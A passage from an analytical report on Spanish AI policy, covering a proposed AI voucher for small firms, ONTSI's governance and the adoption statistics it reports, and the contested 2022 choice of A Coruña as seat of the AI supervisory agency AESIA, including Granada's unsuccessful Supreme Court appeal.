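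On 21 September 2026, Sánchez announced a €600 million voucher scheme to help small firms and the self-employed adopt AI (Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones*, 2026). MuyPymes' *Bono IA para pymes* (2026) gives a target of 25,000 firms, which would mean an average of €24,000 each. That is eight times the average planned for Kit Digital, with one-fortieth as many recipients. The same article warns of another race to sell small firms generic packages.

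Red.es seems the most likely body to run the voucher, because it has experience with Kit Digital and must accept such work from the state, but the government could choose another. On 29 September the scheme was still being designed and had no final requirements, according to Región Digital's *El Bono IA 2027* (2026). Sánchez called the election six days later. Unless the ministry finished the rules during the campaign, the next government will have to decide whether the voucher goes ahead, and it is too early for firms to plan around it.

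### ONTSI and the figures on AI use

The 2002 statute created the observatory as an advisory body attached to Red.es, with a Red.es department to do its work. Its tasks include developing indicators, tracking the government's digital policies and writing an annual report on technology in firms, especially small ones. The acronym ONTSI comes from its older name, the Observatorio Nacional de las Telecomunicaciones y de la Sociedad de la Información. Red.es' *Convocatoria pública para la cobertura de cuatro puestos de alta dirección* still uses that name to announce that Juan Miguel Márquez Fernández had been selected as the observatory's director, after a recruitment process that began in February 2026.

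Under the statute, the observatory also has a plenary of up to thirty members plus its officers. The members represent ministries, regions, business associations, unions, consumers and the national statistics institute (INE), among others, and the plenary should meet at least every four months. González Veracruz chairs it as president of Red.es, so the person who directs AI policy also heads the observatory that tracks its results. She also proposes the observatory's director to the board.

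ONTSI's figures can still be accurate. Its data on AI use in firms come largely from a survey by INE, which is outside the ministry. But ONTSI chooses which figures to highlight and what to compare them with, so an evaluation of SEDIA's own programmes would be more convincing from another body.

INE asks a sample of firms whether they use any of several technologies, such as software that analyses text, recognises images or learns from data. A firm counts as an AI user if it uses at least one, so a company that has tried one tool in one office counts the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. INE asks people about their own use of technology in a separate household survey, and the percentages for firms and people cannot be compared directly.

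The 2024 strategy's starting point of 11.8% predates RedIA's awards, so it does not reflect their effect. The indicator covers only firms with ten or more employees, so it would not capture any effect of Kit Digital or the new voucher on the self-employed and the smallest firms, which are among the main targets of both.

International rankings have similar problems. In Santander, López cited Spain's rank of sixth in the world for adopting generative AI. People can use a free chatbot at home without help from the state, so this high rank is weak evidence that grants to firms are working.

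A rise in the share of firms using AI would be weak evidence that Spanish policy worked. AI tools have become much better and cheaper since 2020, so adoption would have grown without any Spanish programme. RedIA is also too small to noticeably change a national percentage. Many of its grant winners probably used AI already, since they had to propose a development project costing at least €400,000. If so, their grants would not increase the number of firms counted as users.

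Red.es could use its own files to get a much better estimate of what the RedIA grants achieved. It scored over a thousand projects, and firms that narrowly won are probably similar to firms that narrowly lost, so the two groups' sales, productivity and AI use could be compared over several years. Because budgets are regional, the score needed to win may differ between regions, but researchers could allow for this by comparing firms within the same region.

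## How the AI supervisory agency AESIA came to be in A Coruña

The Council of Ministers chose A Coruña as AESIA's seat on 5 December 2022, after a contest between sixteen places. The government ran the contest before the agency existed, under a new policy of placing state bodies outside the capital. Granada, one of the three top-rated bidders, challenged the decision in the Supreme Court and lost.

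### The rules for choosing a seat

Until 2022, a Spanish government could place a new state body anywhere without explaining the choice. BOE's *Real Decreto 209/2022, de 22 de marzo* (2022) introduced a competitive procedure and required the Council of Ministers to give reasons. The government argued that public bodies bring jobs to the places that host them, and that people should be able to deal with the state, or work for it, wherever they live.

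The decree allowed Madrid to bid, but at a disadvantage. According to the preamble, the constitution makes Madrid the capital but has no rule about which towns should host public bodies. The preamble also rejects locating the entire central administration in the capital, and promises a larger state presence in regions where there has been little.

The decree covers agencies, public business entities and similar bodies, but not ministries, so it could not have been used to move SEDIA. It does cover Red.es. However, the Council can move an existing body only in exceptional cases, to improve public services, so in practice the policy applied to new bodies.

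The procedure has six steps:

1. The Council of Ministers opens the contest. It can do this before the body legally exists, if the responsible ministry describes the planned functions and staff.
2. The Consultative Commission sets the criteria within a month. Its members represent nine ministries, and the minister for territorial policy chairs it.
3. Regional parliaments, regional governments and local councils have a month to propose municipalities. They can offer a building, money or help for staff who move.
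4. The ministry that will oversee the body reports on the bids within 20 days.
5. The Commission writes an opinion, in which it can also consider places that did not bid.
6. The Council of Ministers decides and publishes its reasons, within six months of opening the contest.

Nobody outside the central government has a vote at any stage, and the decree contains no points system.

The government did not have to hold a contest for AESIA. A transitional clause made it optional for bodies that an earlier statute had authorised, and the budget law of December 2021 had authorised AESIA. The government deserves credit for holding one anyway, because it gave the losing candidates something to compare and a decision they could challenge.

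### The contest of 2022

The Council of Ministers opened the contest on 13 September 2022. On 27 September it switched to the urgent procedure, which halves the deadlines. The main reasons it gave were that the budget law called for the agency's creation that year and that the coming AI Act would require a national supervisor.

The BOE published the criteria on 5 October in *Orden TER/948/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022). AESIA would need about 40 employees at first and at least 400 square metres of space, and would not be fully operational before June 2023.

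Fourteen bids arrived on time. Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès sent theirs after the deadline and blamed a technical fault. The office that ran the website could not rule out a fault, so the Commission admitted both bids.

The city of Madrid did not bid. Leganés, just south of the capital, was the only bidder from the region. It missed the top category, which means it scored at most 69.6 points out of 87. The government published no assessment of Leganés or of the twelve other bids that missed the top category.

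SEDIA, then part of the economy ministry, assessed the sixteen bids. The request went out on 8 November, and the ministry returned its report two weeks later, on 22 November. The Commission approved its opinion on 5 December, the same day the Council of Ministers made its choice. The Council is unlikely to have spent long on the alternatives, although several of its members' ministries had representatives on the Commission.

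At the same meeting, the Council chose Seville as the seat of the new Spanish Space Agency. The two contests together drew 37 bids from 14 regions, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022).

### How SEDIA marked the bids

BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022) contains the scoring table, the decision, the Commission's opinion and SEDIA's assessment of the three best bids. SEDIA's AI subdirectorate and the Secretary of State's private office agreed on the scale. A bid got 0 on an item it did not mention, 1 if it mentioned the item without supporting data, 2 if it met the criterion and 3 if it met it excellently. Each bid received 29 such marks, for a maximum of 87 points, and counted as "of excellence" if it scored at least 69.6 points (80%).

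| Group | Points | Items |
|---|---|---|
| General elements | 12 | Social and territorial cohesion, public services, unemployment, depopulation (3 each) |
| Needs of the agency | 9 | Building (6), equipment (3) |
| Features of the locality | 48 | Transport (9), universities (9), AI businesses (6), eight narrower items on firms, research, foreign links and public initiatives (3 each) |
| Offers by the bidder | 18 | Transfer of a building, payment of costs and help for staff (9), suitable premises (3), regional government's support (3), impact forecast (3) |

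Cohesion, unemployment and depopulation were much of the reason for the policy, yet together they were worth only 9 of the 87 points. Premises and equipment were worth 15 because they were scored in two groups. SEDIA also gave every bid full marks for public services and road links, so those six points did not affect the ranking.

These weights are reasonable in one respect, since an AI supervisor needs specialists and would struggle to hire them in a town without computer scientists. But the weights also favour cities that already have a technology sector, which are usually not the places that most need a state agency. Bidders did not know the weights, because the October order listed the criteria without points.

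Very different bids could get the same rating on this scale. SEDIA rated both Granada and A Coruña as excellent on publications, although Granada's evidence was 3,498 papers on AI, with 87,041 citations, and A Coruña's was the scientific output of its whole region, Galicia, in every subject.

SEDIA also accepted implausible job forecasts for an agency with 40 employees. When it rated the bids on unemployment, it cited Granada's prediction of about 10,000 new jobs within five years and Alicante's of 33,250 by 2035, without questioning either. It criticised A Coruña for lacking a detailed forecast, although A Coruña's figure of 1,300 jobs was the most believable of the three.

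### The missing totals

SEDIA's report lists the three bids "of excellence" as Granada, Alicante and A Coruña, then gives the individual assessments alphabetically, starting with A Coruña. The first list is in reverse alphabetical order, so it may not be a ranking. If it is, the government picked the lowest of the three.

The order does not include the totals, which would settle this. It describes performance on most items with adjectives such as "optimal" or "very positive", which do not match the four marks on the scale.

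An unsigned spreadsheet on the website of the newspaper El Independiente de Granada converts the adjectives into points, giving A Coruña 83.6, Alicante 83.5 and Granada 79. Someone in Granada would have had little reason to favour A Coruña, so this is mild evidence against the theory that Granada came first.

I would not put much weight on those numbers, though, and two items show why.

A Coruña did not offer to pay the agency's set-up costs. The spreadsheet deducts 0.2 points for this, but under SEDIA's scale an item that a bid does not mention gets 0 out of 3. SEDIA also found that A Coruña had no data to show that the agency would help with unemployment, which should earn 1 point, but the spreadsheet gives it 2.8. Correcting these two items alone lowers A Coruña's total to 79, level with Granada and behind Alicante. The spreadsheet also deducts points from Granada on items that SEDIA described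 without rating, so Granada's total could be higher, and the published text does not show which city came first.

### Why the Commission chose A Coruña

The Commission unanimously recommended A Coruña, according to ESMARTCITY (2022). The strongest argument for the city was its building, which had 1,961 square metres for an agency that expected to grow. This was nearly five times the minimum and about 80% more than either rival offered. The Commission also praised the city's transport links, university and technology firms. The city council promised employees' families help with housing, dental care and nursery fees, as well as Galician lessons.

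The social arguments were much weaker. The Commission added two that are not in SEDIA's report. It said that Galicia had fewer state bodies than its population warranted, without giving figures. It also said that income per person was lower in Galicia (€11,453) than in Spain as a whole (€12,269). But according to Granada's bid, income per person in its province was €10,463, so this argument favoured Granada.

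The Commission also wrote that the unemployment figures confirmed A Coruña's disadvantage, but the city's rate was 10.9%, below the national rate of 12.67%. SEDIA's report gives rates of 19.37% for Alicante and 22.55% for the province of Granada, the highest in Spain. The Commission based its depopulation argument on the decline of rural Galicia, although the agency was going to one of the region's largest cities.

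A better regional argument against Granada was that Andalusia would have received both new agencies on the same day, since the Space Agency was going to Seville. This would have been a fair consideration in a policy meant to spread state bodies around the country, but the Commission did not include it among its reasons.

### Granada's challenge in the Supreme Court

Granada entered the contest with wide support. The Andalusian government backed its bid in the regional gazette, BOJA (2022). According to the Ayuntamiento de Granada, then mayor Francisco Cuenca claimed that the unity of local institutions gave the city an "unbeatable" strength.

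The city council and the University of Granada each appealed the decision to the Supreme Court. BOE (2023) lists the appeals as 2/78/2023 and 2/85/2023, before the Fourth Section of the court's administrative chamber. The December order contained several points they could use: the missing totals, SEDIA's list with Granada at the top, and the Commission's reading of the unemployment figures.

The government had the stronger legal position. The decree requires published criteria, an opinion from the Commission and a reasoned decision, and the government had produced all three. The decree has no points system, so SEDIA's marks were only advice and would not have bound the Council of Ministers even if Granada had clearly come first.

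The court first refused Granada's request to suspend the decision. It saw no risk of an irreversible situation, since the agency could still move if the city later won. The court did not examine an association's request because it held that the association had no standing.

Granada then lost the case itself. According to Ahora Granada's *La alcaldesa de Granada califica la sentencia del Supremo sobre la Aesia*, the central point of the judgment was the Council of Ministers' right to make the final, reasoned choice. The judgment probably dates from around December 2023, since the article places the government's decision a year earlier.

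Granada's new mayor called the judgment "unjust", and the provincial and Andalusian governments called the original choice "partisan". Party control alone does not support that charge, since in December 2022 both cities had Socialist mayors and the conservative People's Party governed both regions.

If the choice belongs to the Council of Ministers, a losing city can challenge the decision over a missing step or missing reasons, but it will rarely win by showing that its bid was better. This makes it more important for the government to publish the marks. The government has kept the procedure and used it again in June 2026 to choose the seat of a new transport accident investigation authority, as BOE's *Acuerdo por el que se determina la sede física de la Autoridad* (2026) records.

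### The agency in its new city

AESIA's legal basis is the *Estatuto de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial* (BOE, 2023), which the government approved that August. As a state agency, AESIA manages its own affairs but comes under SEDIA.

A Coruña offered a building called La Terraza. The ministry and the city signed the agreement to transfer it on 18 June 2024, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024). Under the 2022 decree, a city that breaks its promises may have to pay the costs of setting up the agency, and the Commission can propose a new contest.

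La Terraza, the building that had greatly helped A Coruña's bid, was still not ready for use more than two years after the decision. AESIA's employees worked remotely until February 2025, when they moved into a temporary seat on the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría while La Terraza was completely refurbished (ESMARTCITY, 2025). Granada had promised premises that could open in June 2023, but they would have stood empty at first because AESIA did not yet have a statute.

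Ignasi Belda Reig was director-general in July 2025, when he signed a resolution in BOE (2025).

Under the 2022 plans, the agency was to inspect and fine, but also to run sandboxes, set up a voluntary certificate for firms, give training, award prizes and advise companies on using AI. AESIA cannot yet fine a company for breaching the AI Act because the AI bill lapsed.

### Independence from SEDIA

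When the contest opened for bids, the Commission's criteria described a future agency with "full" organic and functional independence from public administrations. The agency that the government created is less independent. Six of the eight members of its governing board represent ministries, and the other two are an AI expert and the director-general, according to Casadomo (2025). The agency is also attached to the department that promotes AI.

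The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The doubt about AESIA validating SEDIA's own ALIA models also applies to any system that a ministry on the agency's board wants to use. Even if nobody gives an improper order, a director who expects trouble from the board may choose other cases.

The counterargument is that an agency can be attached to a ministry without taking its orders on individual cases. AESIA's board members come from several ministries, not all of which share SEDIA's interest in promoting AI. Courts can also review the agency's decisions. Anyone who objected to Belda's July 2025 resolution could ask AESIA to reconsider or go straight to a regional high court, whereas appeals against Red.es decisions go to the Secretary of State first. The AI Act is also largely a product-safety law, and governments often leave product safety to ministries.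 A small new agency also benefits from access to SEDIA's specialists.

This reply is convincing for routine checks on private products, but much less so for systems that the state funds, buys or builds, where the government would be supervising itself. AESIA's distance from Madrid does not help, because independence depends on who appoints the director, sits on the board and controls the budget. The next government will have to pass a law if it wants AESIA to issue fines. The same law could require a fixed term and a vote in Congress for AESIA's director, as at the data protection agency.
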